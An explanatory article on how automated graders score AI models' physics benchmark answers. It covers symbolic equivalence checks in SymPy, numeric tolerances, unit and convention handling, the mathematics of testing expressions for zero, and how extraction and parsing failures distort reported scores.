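# How automated graders check physics answers: symbolic equivalence, numeric tolerance, units and partial credit

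## What an automated physics grader has to decide

Physics benchmarks measure how well AI models solve physics problems. Each problem comes with a reference answer, called the key. A language model writes out a solution to each problem, and its score is based on how often its final answers match the keys. Checking the answers by hand would be tedious with hundreds of problems and dozens of models, so a program called the grader does it.

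Matching answers is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but many physics problems end in a formula or a measured quantity, and both can be written correctly in many forms. In *Overview of AI Grading of Physics Olympiad Exams*, McGinness (2025) gives the example of Kepler's third law solved for the period of an orbit, where √(4π²r³/GM), r√(4π²r/GM), r²√(4π²/GMr) and 2π√(r³/GM) are all the same answer. A grader that compared answers character by character with one of these forms would reject the other three.

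### From a page of text to a verdict

Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, collected 500 problems, from high-school to Physics Olympiad level, each with a single formula as its answer. In one of them the solver analyses the acceleration of a ball and derives the tension in the top string. The key is

T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l

where m is a mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, v₀ a speed and l a length. Suppose three models answer as follows:

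- 2m(g + 2v₀²/l), which is the key with a common factor taken out
- 19.6m + 4mv₀²/l, which is the key with 9.8 m/s² put in for g
- 2mg + 2mv₀²/l, which has a wrong coefficient in the second term

The grader first has to find the answer, which is one line of a solution that can run to pages. Qiu and colleagues' grader takes the contents of the last box, a frame that models can put around a result in LaTeX, the typesetting language they use for formulas. The grader in *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of hospital radiation calculations, also starts with the last box. If there is none, it tries a line that announces the answer, then the last equation, then the last number. Using the last number is risky because it may belong to an aside. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a shift of up to 10 points on the mathematics benchmark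 MATH from answer extraction alone.

The grader next parses the answer, turning typeset symbols into a structure that a program can calculate with. Most of the graders discussed here use SymPy, a free Python library for exact algebra. Parsing is difficult because LaTeX records how a formula looks and only loosely what it means. For example, "mg" is mass times gravity in the string problem but milligrams in another. To parse answers, the grader for *CMPhysBench*, a benchmark of 520 questions on condensed matter physics (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), strips the box, handles omitted multiplication signs, unifies different minus signs, deletes phrases such as "Final Answer:" and balances brackets.

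Normalisation then removes differences that carry no meaning. Qiu and colleagues simplify both formulas, treating every symbol as positive to save computing time. This assumption also affects which answers match, because √(r²) equals r only when r is not negative, and two of the four forms of Kepler's law rely on that.

The grader can then subtract the response from the key and simplify the difference, or substitute numbers for the letters and check whether the results agree. SymPy's equality test, which Qiu and colleagues use, combines the two methods. The difference is zero for the factored response and 2mv₀²/l for the response with the wrong coefficient. For the decimal response it is 2mg − 19.6m, which is also not zero, because g has no numerical value in SymPy.

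So the verdicts are one acceptance and two rejections. A physicist would call the decimal response right, at least near the Earth's surface and in SI units. But the PHYBench rules exclude decimal approximations, along with equations such as T/m − 2g = 4v₀²/l, so by those rules the rejection is correct. A correct response has to answer the question in the form requested. In *Physics* (2025), an analysis of 173 wrong answers from one mid-ranked model attributed 28 to form: the physics was right, but the response gave a qualitative statement where the problem required a formula, left out a requested quantity, or ended with conflicting answers. It seems unfair to blame the grader for rejecting those responses.

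A grader can also fail to reach a verdict because the parser crashes or the algebra runs out of time. Qiu and colleagues' grader gives such a response zero, the same as a wrong answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, argues for counting these failures separately from wrong answers, and her results support this. One of the four graders she tested on mathematics answers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of correct rewrites of the key. It accepted every one it judged, so it needs a better parser rather than a change to its equality test.

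A grader can correctly accept a final answer even when the derivation is unsound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 physics solutions with a correct final answer.

### Types of answer

PHYBench simplifies grading by allowing only one type of answer. Wang and colleagues sort the answers in their benchmark into five types. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of research-level physics problems, adds a sixth, the executable function. The string problem can illustrate each type.

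| Type | Example | What the grader compares |
|---|---|---|
| Number with unit | 17.8 N, for m = 0.5 kg, l = 1 m, v₀ = 2 m/s | The value after unit conversion, within a tolerance |
| Expression | 2mg + 4mv₀²/l | Whether the difference from the key is zero |
| Equation | Tl = 2mgl + 4mv₀² | The two equations, each with all its terms on one side |
| Tuple | (T₁, T₂), the tensions in two strings | Each component, in order |
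| Interval | 0 ≤ v₀ ≤ 3 m/s, if the string breaks above 27.8 N | Both endpoints, and whether each belongs to the interval |
| Function | Python code that returns T from m, v₀ and l | The outputs on test inputs |

A tolerance is the largest difference from the key at which a number still counts as correct. It can be absolute (0.1 N) or relative (1% of the key).

Equations need more care than expressions. The equation in the table is the answer key's equation with both sides multiplied by l, so subtracting one from the other does not give zero, even though both describe the same tension. The grader in *OlympiadBench* (2024) therefore moves all the terms of each equation to one side and divides one result by the other.

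When an answer is a tuple, the benchmark designer has to decide how much credit a partly correct one earns. CritPt requires every component to match. Wang and colleagues average the components' scores, so a pair with one correct member earns at least half. The designer also has to decide whether order matters. The grading instructions in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) require the correct order for ordered tuples but not for sets. This is sensible, but a grader that sees only two numbers in brackets may not be able to tell whether they are an ordered tuple or a set.

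### What physics adds

All of this applies to mathematics as well. Physics answers also depend on units, measured constants and conventions, and the answer key often states only some of these.

A grader has to decide how to compare units. The grader in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), an early example, removed the unit from a numeric answer and compared what was left. Under that rule, 17.8 kN would wrongly match an answer key of 17.8 N, while the correct answer 17,800 mN would not match. Later graders convert units instead. Most conversions only require multiplication, but the grader in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also handles scales with an offset, such as Celsius and Kelvin. A grader also has to distinguish between units that have the same dimensions. The gray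 (absorbed radiation dose) and the sievert (dose weighted for biological effect) are both joules per kilogram, so a grader that checked only dimensions would treat them as interchangeable. Nusrat's grader distinguishes them.

Differences in the values used for constants cause smaller discrepancies. With g = 9.8 m/s² the string tension in the table is 17.80 N, and with g = 9.81 m/s² it is 17.81 N. Both answers are acceptable. The *OlympiadBench* grader's default tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would reject the second, so its designers allow a wider tolerance for physics.

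Differences in convention can cause errors too large for any sensible tolerance to cover. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a CritPt problem about the energy of a lattice of interacting spins. The problem sets the coupling strength to 1 without saying whether it multiplies Pauli matrices σ or spin operators S = σ/2. Both readings are standard, but every term in the energy is a product of two such operators, so the second reading gives a quarter of the energy of the first.

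Benchmark designers handle this in a few ways. The environmental-science grader stores several accepted values for one quantity, to cover alternative signs and conventions. The scorers for *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built on theoretical physics research, went further on a problem that asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N". They accepted derivatives with respect to either N or log N, as long as the choice was stated and used consistently. A grader that reads only the final formula cannot apply that rule, because the convention may be stated pages earlier.

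A grader also has to decide whether to accept approximations. Qiu and colleagues criticise an *OlympiadBench* problem that asks how fast air must rise to keep a soap bubble from falling. Models answered u = 2ρₛR₀gt/(3η), in terms of the film's density and thickness, the bubble's radius and the viscosity of air. The answer key has a second term, for the slightly denser air inside the bubble, which contains quantities the question did not list. With the numbers given elsewhere in the same problem, this term is about 0.4% of the first. A numeric check with a 1% tolerance would accept the models' answer, but a symbolic check rejects it because the two expressions are not equivalent.

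### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that it marks correct. (Much of the literature calls them false negatives and false positives.)

Ansari and colleagues report a false rejection from PHYBench. The problem was to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth resting on top. The reference answer is √6P/18, and GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer, but the grader scored the response zero. SymPy handles this algebra easily, so the error was probably in extraction or parsing.

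When fixed code accepts a wrong answer, the cause tends to be its tolerance. One of the graders Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so if the key to a counting problem is 10,000, it wrongly accepts 10,001. In physics, the risk is that a tolerance will accept an answer that leaves out a small effect. Nusrat describes a radiotherapy calculation in which omitting a correction for distance raises the result by 3.0%. His 1% tolerance catches the mistake, but the environmental-science grader's 5% tolerance would miss it.

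How much do such errors matter to a benchmark score? Let p be the model's true accuracy, FR the fraction of correct answers that the grader rejects, and FA the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. A share p of the answers is correct, and the grader accepts 1 − FR of those. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and it accepts FA of those. So

observed score = p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers (FR) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (FA), a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39%, because the errors nearly cancel. A model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%, about a third too high, because it produces more wrong answers for the grader to accept by mistake. The measured gap between the two models also shrinks, from 30 points to 25.5.

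*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for language models that act as graders. The two kinds of error cancel at p = FA/(FA + FR), which is one third in the example. Below that point the observed score is too high, and above it the score is too low. Someone who has measured both error rates on hand-labelled responses can calculate p from the observed score as p = (observed score − FA)/(1 − FR − FA). The paper credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

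FR is a fraction of the correct answers, but published figures often have another denominator, so it is easy to use the wrong number for FR. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based grader made 52 false rejections on 500 mathematics problems, or 10.4% of all responses. In one of them, it rejected 0.028672 against a key of 448/15625, which is the same number. If 350 of the 500 responses were correct, FR would be 14.9%. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to review the 56 PHYBench questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists attributed 40 to grader error, 13 to a flawed question or key and 3 to the model. But 40 out of 56 is a fraction of rejected questions, so it does not give FR either.

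FR and FA also vary somewhat between models, although the formula treats them as fixed properties of the grader. A model that often writes decimals or ends its answers with a full stop will have more correct answers rejected than an equally able model that doesn't. If both models have a true accuracy of 40% and an FA of 5%, the one with an FR of 10% will score 39% and the one with an FR of 30% will score 31%. Something like this seems to have happened on PHYBench. In Ansari and colleagues' tests, the original grader gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After expert review, with a different grader, they scored 89.9% and 90.2%. The review also dropped 13 of the 100 questions, but that can explain at most 13 points of the original 20-point gap. Most of the rest probably came from the change of grader, together with a new prompt that may have changed how the models wrote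 their answers.

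## What mathematics says about testing expressions for equality

Two formulas A and B are equal when A − B is zero for every value of their variables. A grader that compares formulas therefore needs only a test for zero. A test that always gives the right answer exists for some kinds of formula, but no such test can exist for a slightly larger kind.

Two expressions are equivalent only if they are equal for every allowed value of their variables. Suppose a problem asks for the resistance of two resistors in parallel. The answer key is R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂), but a model mistakenly treats the resistors as equal and responds with (R₁ + R₂)/4. Both formulas give R/2 when R₁ and R₂ have the same value R, but they differ whenever R₁ and R₂ are different, so the response is wrong.

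### Polynomials and rational functions

A polynomial combines numbers and variables using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Multiplying out every bracket, collecting the terms with the same powers and putting them in a fixed order gives its normal form. Each polynomial has exactly one, so two polynomials agree everywhere if and only if their normal forms match. This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so the equality of polynomials is decidable.

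Rational functions, which are fractions of polynomials, take one more step. The grader puts the difference over a common denominator and expands the numerator. For the resistors,

R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/4 = −(R₁ − R₂)²/(4(R₁ + R₂))

The numerator expands to −R₁² + 2R₁R₂ − R₂². Because terms remain, the response is wrong. If the model had answered 1/(1/R₁ + 1/R₂), every term in the numerator would have cancelled. The string-tension formula in the previous section is also a rational function, so this method can confirm that any algebraic rearrangement of it is equivalent.

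SymPy's == operator compares the form of two expressions, so it treats a(1 + b) and a + ab as different, an example given in SymPy's list of frequently asked questions. Subtracting one from the other does not automatically give zero either. The programmer has to call `expand`, which multiplies out the brackets, or `cancel`, which, according to the library's paper, *SymPy* (2016), rewrites a rational function as one fraction with the common factors removed. A grader that relied on == alone would reject a correct answer because it was factored.

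The method needs exact coefficients. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero, which the method would treat as a nonzero term. The method can also be slow. A product of 30 brackets, each the sum of two different variables, expands to 2³⁰ terms, or just over a billion, though physics answers rarely get that large.

### Richardson's theorem

Many physics answers contain sines, exponentials and square roots, and no general test for zero covers them. In *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968), Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, substitution of one expression into another, the exponential function, the sine and the absolute value. He proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary expression of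 this kind and decide whether it is zero for every real x.

The proof builds on an earlier result that no algorithm can always decide whether an equation in whole numbers has a solution, if the equation may contain powers such as 2ⁿ. Richardson could write such equations with his functions, since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number and exp(x ln 2) is 2ˣ. For each equation he constructed an expression A(x) that is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution. The expression |A| − A is zero wherever A is positive or zero, and −2A wherever A is negative, so it is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always recognise zero could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, which is impossible.

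That argument relies heavily on the absolute value. Without it, the theorem covers only whether an expression is ever negative. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965--1975* (2025), a history of computer algebra, reports that including the absolute value made the result a bit controversial at the time. But physics formulas can contain it implicitly, because √(x²) is |x| for real x.

Later mathematicians looked for the smallest set of functions that makes the problem undecidable. Laczkovich, in *Elementary functions*, considers the related question of whether an expression has a real root. The smallest class for which he knows this to be undecidable uses only whole-number coefficients, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x sin(xⁿ)). If cos(xⁿ) replaces the nested sine, a program can decide whether there is a root in a given interval, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about algebraic relations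 between exponentials. The expressions in the undecidable class are therefore close to ordinary formulas, though few physics answers put one sine inside another.

Even constants, which have no variables, are difficult to test for equality in principle. According to the survey *Undecidable problems* (2012), it is unclear whether an algorithm can recognise when e^(eʳ) + eˢ + t is zero, where r, s and t are rational. Richardson devised a procedure for testing constants made from elementary functions. According to *Calcium* (2020), which presents software for exact arithmetic, the procedure always succeeds if Schanuel's conjecture is true and would run forever on a counterexample. Apparently nobody has implemented it in full. *What is a closed-form number?* takes the view that the procedure more or less solves the problem in practice.

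I would be wrong to blame Richardson's theorem for most grading errors, and so would a benchmark designer.

The expressions in his proof encode whole-number equations, and physics answers are unlikely to look like those expressions. The theorem shows that no grader can be right about every possible expression, but it does not imply that any particular pair of formulas is hard to compare. Graders mostly run into ordinary limits of their software.

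### How simplify and equals work

SymPy's tutorial recommends testing whether two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and checking whether `simplify` reduces the difference to 0. For example, `simplify` returns 0 for (x + 1)² − (x² + 2x + 1), but 4x for (x + 1)² − (x² − 2x + 1).

SymPy's `simplify` function tries a range of rewriting routines and uses heuristics to pick the simplest result. Its reference page, *Simplify*, warns that "simplification" is not a well-defined term and that the strategies may change in later versions. The same response could therefore pass under one version and fail under another, so a benchmark should state which version it uses. The page recommends narrower functions where possible, because their behaviour is well defined.

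If the difference between two formulas simplifies to zero, they are equal, provided that every rewriting step was valid, but they may still be equal if it doesn't, because the software may have missed a step. The math.js documentation page *Function symbolicEqual* includes the same caveat about a similar test in that JavaScript library. Wolfram's documentation for Mathematica gives the example of log(√2 + √3) and ½ log(5 + 2√6), which are equal because (√2 + √3)² = 5 + 2√6. Mathematica's standard equality test does not determine whether they are equal, and the more powerful `FullSimplify` is needed to prove it. A symbolic check therefore tends to err by rejecting correct answers.

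SymPy's `equals` adds numerical evidence. It draws on another function, `is_constant`, and SymPy's *Core*, the reference for both, describes most of the procedure:

1. Simplify the difference. If the result is 0, return True.
2. Evaluate the difference at two random points. If the values differ, it is not constant and so cannot be zero everywhere. Return False.
3. If the values agree, differentiate with respect to each variable. If every derivative is zero, the difference is constant.
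4. Evaluate that constant numerically to see whether it is zero, as long as the result has meaningful digits.
5. If none of this settles the matter, return None.

SymPy's developers have described a True result from `equals` in different ways. In the mailing-list discussion *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, Meurer warned that it could be wrong because random numerical tests prove nothing. The reference page describes a more careful procedure, in which agreement at two random points does not decide the result by itself. Under that procedure, a wrong True should be rare.

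According to SymPy's *Development Tips*, `equals` returns None when it cannot decide whether two expressions are equal. Smith and Robert (2012), in *what does Equal and == do in sympy*, discuss how this can happen even for an expression that is zero. With z = x + iy, for instance, `equals` has returned None for (azⁿ + bzⁿ⁻¹ + c)/zⁿ and a + b/z + c/zⁿ, although dividing each term of the numerator by zⁿ turns the first into the second. Python treats None as false in an "if" statement, so a grader that relies on one will mark an undecided answer wrong unless the programmer handles None separately.

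### Spot evaluation and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma

Spot evaluation means substituting numbers for the variables in both formulas and comparing the results. If the results differ by more than rounding error at even one valid point, the formulas are different. Equal results may be a coincidence, as with the resistors at R₁ = R₂, so spot evaluation is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

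For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of a coincidence. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so x²y³z has total degree 6. Let P be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. Then

probability that P = 0 ≤ d/|S|

where |S| is the number of values in S. With one variable this is easy to see: P has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can be roots. The proof for several variables adds them one at a time.

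The numerator for the resistors has degree 2. If S is the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, the lemma gives a probability of at most 2 in a million that the wrong answer matches the key. The true probability is 1 in a million, the chance of drawing the same value for R₁ and R₂.

For d = 6 and |S| = 10⁶, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁶ for one point. For three independent points it is (6 × 10⁻⁶)³, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound holds for every wrong answer of that degree, however closely it resembles the key and however many variables it has. But the points must be random. A grader that always set every variable to 1 would accept (R₁ + R₂)/4, and would accept mv in place of mv².

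The lemma also assumes exact arithmetic and an exact comparison, whereas a typical numerical check uses rounded numbers and a tolerance. For example, if one formula for the potential energy mgh uses g = 9.8 and another uses 9.81, their difference is 0.01mh. This is a nonzero polynomial, so an exact comparison at random points would almost certainly distinguish the formulas. But their values differ by about 0.1% at every point, so a grader with a 1% tolerance would accept the answer no matter how many points it tried.

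Transcendental functions such as sines and exponentials cause a different problem because they have no degree and can have infinitely many roots. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so it would be zero at all million values in S. Drawing random real numbers avoids this in theory. Most formulas in physics are analytic over the range of interest, meaning that they equal a power series near each point, and a nonzero analytic function on a connected range has probability 0 of being zero at a random real point. This can fail for formulas with absolute values. For example, |x| − x is zero for every positive x but not for negative x.

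Computers cannot take full advantage of that result because they round numbers. Standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits. Suppose the key for the voltage on a charging capacitor is V(1 − e^(−t/RC)) and a model outputs V, the final voltage. At any time beyond 38RC, the exponential is too small to change the rounded result, so the two formulas give the same number.

### A false acceptance in relativity

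A more realistic mistake is to use a Newtonian formula in a relativistic problem. The kinetic energy of a particle with mass m and speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Suppose a model answers ½mv². Dividing both by mc² leaves γ − 1 for the key and v²/2c² for the response. The power series

γ − 1 = v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ + …

starts with the response, so at low speeds the relative difference is about 3v²/4c².

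| v/c | Key, γ − 1 | Response, v²/2c² | Difference, relative to key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005000 | 0.00005000 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 | 0.005038 | 0.005000 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.1547 | 0.1250 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.294 | 0.405 | 69% |

With a 1% tolerance, a grader accepts the wrong answer at any speed below about 0.115c. If it draws v uniformly between 0 and c, it has an 11.5% chance of accepting the wrong answer after testing one point and a 0.15% chance after testing three. If it draws v between 1 and 10 kilometres per second and uses the real value of c, it always accepts the wrong answer, however many points it tests.

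A symbolic check avoids this difficulty because the difference between the formulas does not simplify to zero. But it would also reject ½mv² in a problem that says the particle is slow, if the key were the relativistic formula. Sampling at low speeds would work better there. The right sample points depend on the range of conditions in the problem, which the two formulas alone do not specify. A benchmark designer could store a range for each variable along with the key.

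### Assumptions about the variables

A variable's range also affects symbolic checks. The identity √(x²) = x holds only for x ≥ 0, and SymPy treats variables as complex by default, so it does not simplify √(x²). If the programmer declares x positive, SymPy simplifies the expression to x, as the forms of Kepler's law in the previous section require.

A grader can safely assume that masses, lengths and temperatures are positive, but not charges, displacements or velocity components. For example, the strength of the electric field at distance r from a charge q is k|q|/r², where k is a constant. The answer kq/r² is incorrect because it gives a negative strength when q is negative. A grader that declares every symbol positive replaces |q| with q and accepts this incorrect answer. Spot evaluation with only positive numbers would accept it too.

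The declarations also have to be consistent. SymPy's *Assumptions*, a guide to these settings, shows that two symbols with the same name count as different if only one is declared positive. If a grader creates positive symbols for the key and default ones for the response, x − x does not cancel, and the grader can reject a response identical to the key. `posify` can help by replacing the symbols in an expression with positive ones, but the grader has to use the same replacements on both sides.

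### Branch cuts and singular points

A square root, logarithm or inverse sine has more than one possible value, and software has to choose one. For √z, SymPy uses the usual principal branch, whose value jumps across a branch cut along the negative real axis. This choice breaks some familiar rules, such as √(ab) = √a√b, which fails when a = b = −1 because the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. Wolfram's *Algebraic Manipulation* notes that expanding (ab)ᶜ to aᶜbᶜ is in general correct only for positive real a and b, yet Mathematica's `PowerExpand` does it anyway. The identity arcsin(sin x) = x holds only between −π/2 and π/2, and SymPy has an option, off by default, to cancel the two functions without checking that x is in that range.

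Spot evaluation can accidentally pick values on a branch cut. The lower launch angle that gives a projectile a range R on level ground is ½ arcsin(gR/v²), which equals ½ arctan(gR/√(v⁴ − g²R²)) when the target is within reach. If the grader draws g = 5, R = 8 and v = 3, then gR/v² is 40/9, and no real angle has a sine greater than 1. Python's ordinary arcsine function raises an error. Its complex version returns a value, but the two forms have imaginary parts of opposite sign, so a correct answer appears wrong. The relativistic formula has a similar problem. If the grader treats c as an ordinary variable and draws v and c from the same range, v exceeds c about half the time, which makes γ imaginary.

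Division by zero causes failures too. The amplitude of an undamped oscillator driven at frequency ω is F/(m|ω₀² − ω²|), where F is the size of the driving force and ω₀ is the natural frequency. If the grader sets every variable to 1, the denominator is zero and even the answer key has no value. The grader should replace an invalid point with a new one, because counting it as a mismatch would reject a correct answer, and skipping it would leave fewer points to catch a wrong one.

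### Rounding and cancellation

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels their leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error. At v = 1 m/s, v²/c² is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 − v²/c² to exactly 1, so γ evaluates to 1 and γ − 1 to 0. The equivalent formula γ²v²/((γ + 1)c²) avoids the subtraction and correctly gives 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. A grader that uses a relative tolerance and has γ − 1 as its key therefore rejects the equivalent formula at that speed. It accepts the Newtonian answer if the key is the second formula instead.

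More digits usually help, and SymPy can calculate as many as the programmer requests, but they cannot prove that a difference is exactly zero. The reference page for `equals` gives the example of cos²(1) + sin²(1) − 1, where all the digits cancel and SymPy treats the result as having no reliable precision. No fixed number of digits is always enough to show that two constants differ, either. *Calcium* gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1. Distinguishing it from 1 takes about 65 digits for N = 5 and about 9,600 for N = 10.

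More familiar constants can also be close enough to pass a loose comparison as equal. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) notes that π + 20 and e^π differ by less than 0.001, or about 0.004% of either number. Because these expressions have no variables to sample, the grader can only calculate more digits and use a tighter tolerance.

### From theorems to error rates

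None of these results gives the error rates FR and FA for a working grader. The probability in the Schwartz–Zippel lemma comes from drawing random points for one fixed pair of formulas, whereas FA depends on the wrong answers a model gives, which are not random. Models may drop small terms or use a formula outside its range of validity, and a tolerance can hide these mistakes. If 2% of a model's wrong answers agree with the key to within the tolerance throughout the sampling range, FA for spot evaluation is at least 2%, however many points the grader uses.

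FR depends just as much on what models write. SymPy's tutorial says that simplifying the difference works quite well for most common expressions, but it gives no figure, and answers to Olympiad problems may not resemble the expressions it considers common. Measuring either rate requires a sample of real responses that physicists have marked by hand.

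## How released graders check symbolic answers

Universities used computers to mark formulas long before language models could write them. WeBWorK, a homework system that began at the University of Rochester in the 1990s, evaluates the student's formula and the teacher's at random points and compares the values. STACK, which the mathematician Chris Sangwin began developing in 2004, sends both formulas to the computer algebra system Maxima. Its standard test simplifies the difference between them and checks whether the result is zero.

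Students type answers into these systems in a fixed notation, such as 2*m*g. STACK shows students its interpretation of a formula before marking it. A student who sees that STACK has treated mg as a single variable can correct the input without losing marks. An AI model usually answers in LaTeX and never receives the grader's interpretation.

Several teams have published the rules, and often the code, of their graders for AI models. The rules show what a grader should do with a given answer, but not how often it makes mistakes.

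### From LaTeX to a verdict in PHYBench

PHYBench's grader takes the formula in the response's last box. It first cleans up the LaTeX, for instance by deleting formatting commands and whole "environments" (the blocks that LaTeX uses for matrices, multi-line equations and so on), and converts what is left into a SymPy expression with a library called latex2sympy_extended. It then simplifies the formula and the key, treating every symbol as positive, and compares the two with `equals`. The response scores 100 if the result is True and 0 otherwise.

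A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. If a model boxes its formula and then boxes a numerical example, the grader checks the example instead of the formula. The grader may also remove a formula along with the multi-line environment that contains it. Only True earns credit, so a correct answer scores 0 if `equals` returns None.

The conversion to SymPy is probably the most fragile step. Qiu and colleagues use the formula 2L sin ωt to illustrate how SymPy stores an expression. A physicist knows that t belongs inside the sine, because ωt is an angle and ω alone is not. LaTeX doesn't record this, so a parser could also read the formula as t times the sine of ω. If the key and the response both omit the brackets, the parser misreads both in the same way and they still match. If only one has brackets, the parser may read them differently and the grader may reject a correct response.

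Even when the parser works correctly, a correct answer can be rejected because it writes a constant differently from the key. Suppose the key for an electric potential is Q/(4πε₀r) and a model answers kQ/r, where k is Coulomb's constant, 1/(4πε₀). SymPy treats k as an unknown variable, so the difference between the two expressions does not simplify to zero. The same happens with h and ħ, which differ by a factor of 2π. A programmer could give the grader a list of such definitions, but k can also be Boltzmann's constant or a spring's stiffness, so the list would have to change from problem to problem.

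Qiu and colleagues examined an *OlympiadBench* problem that asks for the power radiated by a charge q with acceleration a, using dimensional analysis. That method cannot supply the numerical factor, so the solver has to choose a symbol for it, and there is no standard one. One model answer was Kq²a²/(ε₀c³), and another used C instead of K. The benchmark's key was faulty, but the answer with C would have failed against even a correct key that used K, because SymPy treats K and C as different symbols.

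False acceptances are harder to produce under these rules. The most likely cause is the assumption that every symbol is positive, which could hide sign errors in PHYBench's electromagnetism problems.

Crashes also score 0, and Qiu and colleagues say they are particularly common among distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 25% on PHYBench, and a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored below 3%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the small models struggle with long chains of reasoning or with picturing the physical situation. That may well be right, but some of the gap could come from formatting, and the score doesn't show how much.

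### The plain symbolic check and its time limit

The simplest grader of this kind comes from a mathematics benchmark, *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), which contains 522 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America. The grader cleans up the boxed answer and the key, parses both with SymPy's `parse_latex`, subtracts one from the other and runs `simplify`. The response passes if the result is 0. The grader has no numerical check to fall back on.

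The cleaning step expands shorthand (LaTeX users can write a half as \frac12, which some parsers reject), removes spaces, deletes the commas in large numbers and strips words such as "degrees" and "dollars". These rules suit competition mathematics, where the question usually determines the unit. In physics they would let 30 degrees match a key of 30 radians. Deleting commas also creates a small risk that if a model writes the two solutions 1 and 200 as "1,200", the grader might read them as the single number 1200.

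The grader marks a response wrong if either answer fails to parse, if any other error occurs, or if the comparison takes more than five seconds. Some limit is necessary because `simplify` can run for a very long time on a complicated expression, and a benchmark has thousands of comparisons. But a limit in seconds makes the verdict depend on the computer, although Gulati and colleagues describe the grader as deterministic. A comparison that takes four seconds and passes on one machine could take six on another and fail. The grader logs its timeouts and errors, so someone rerunning the benchmark could at least count them.

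Checks are most likely to time out on long answers with many symbols, which are common in physics. A sensible precaution is to try faster tests first. If expanding the brackets in the difference between the two answers gives zero, the grader doesn't need to call `simplify`.

One of the Putnam problems shows that a grader can reject a correct answer however much time it is given. The problem defines a sequence that starts x₀ = 1, x₁ = 5, x₂ = 26, x₃ = 136, x₄ = 712 and asks for a formula for x₂₀₀₇. These values all fit xₙ = 2ⁿ⁻¹F₂ₙ₊₃, where Fₙ is the nth Fibonacci number, so x₂₀₀₇ is 2²⁰⁰⁶F₄₀₁₇. A grader with no definition of the Fibonacci numbers would treat F₄₀₁₇ as a variable. The correct answer written in powers of the golden ratio would also fail, because the key that Gulati and colleagues print has the exponent 3997 instead of 4017.

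### Adding a numerical check

In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) built a benchmark of 35,368 problems by systematically altering 100 originals. The problems are pure university mathematics, covering integrals, limits, series and differential equations. One answer key is ½√x, which Mathematica gives as e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)). A grader has to recognise the two forms as equal, and Shalyt and colleagues use two tests to make that more likely.

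The symbolic test, as usual, simplifies the difference between the submitted answer and the reference answer. The numerical test compares the two at five random points, with a relative tolerance of 0.002%. Shalyt and colleagues present the pair as a way to prevent false rejections, which implies that an answer only has to pass one test.

SymPy does need the help. To make some of the problems harder, Shalyt and colleagues inserted complicated expressions that equal 1, such as

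sinh(log(u + √(u² + 1)))/u

The "hard" category contained five expressions equal to 1, and SymPy failed to recognise two of them as 1. A grader that used only the symbolic test would reject a correct answer that still contained either of those two. If the grader evaluated the answer at random points instead, both expressions would equal 1 to within rounding error, and the answer would pass.

A grader that accepts an answer if it passes either test will accept every wrong answer that gets past at least one of them. This is a small problem in mathematics, since checking five random points with a tolerance of 0.002% will catch most wrong formulas. It is a bigger problem in physics, where a wrong answer is often a good approximation to the right one.

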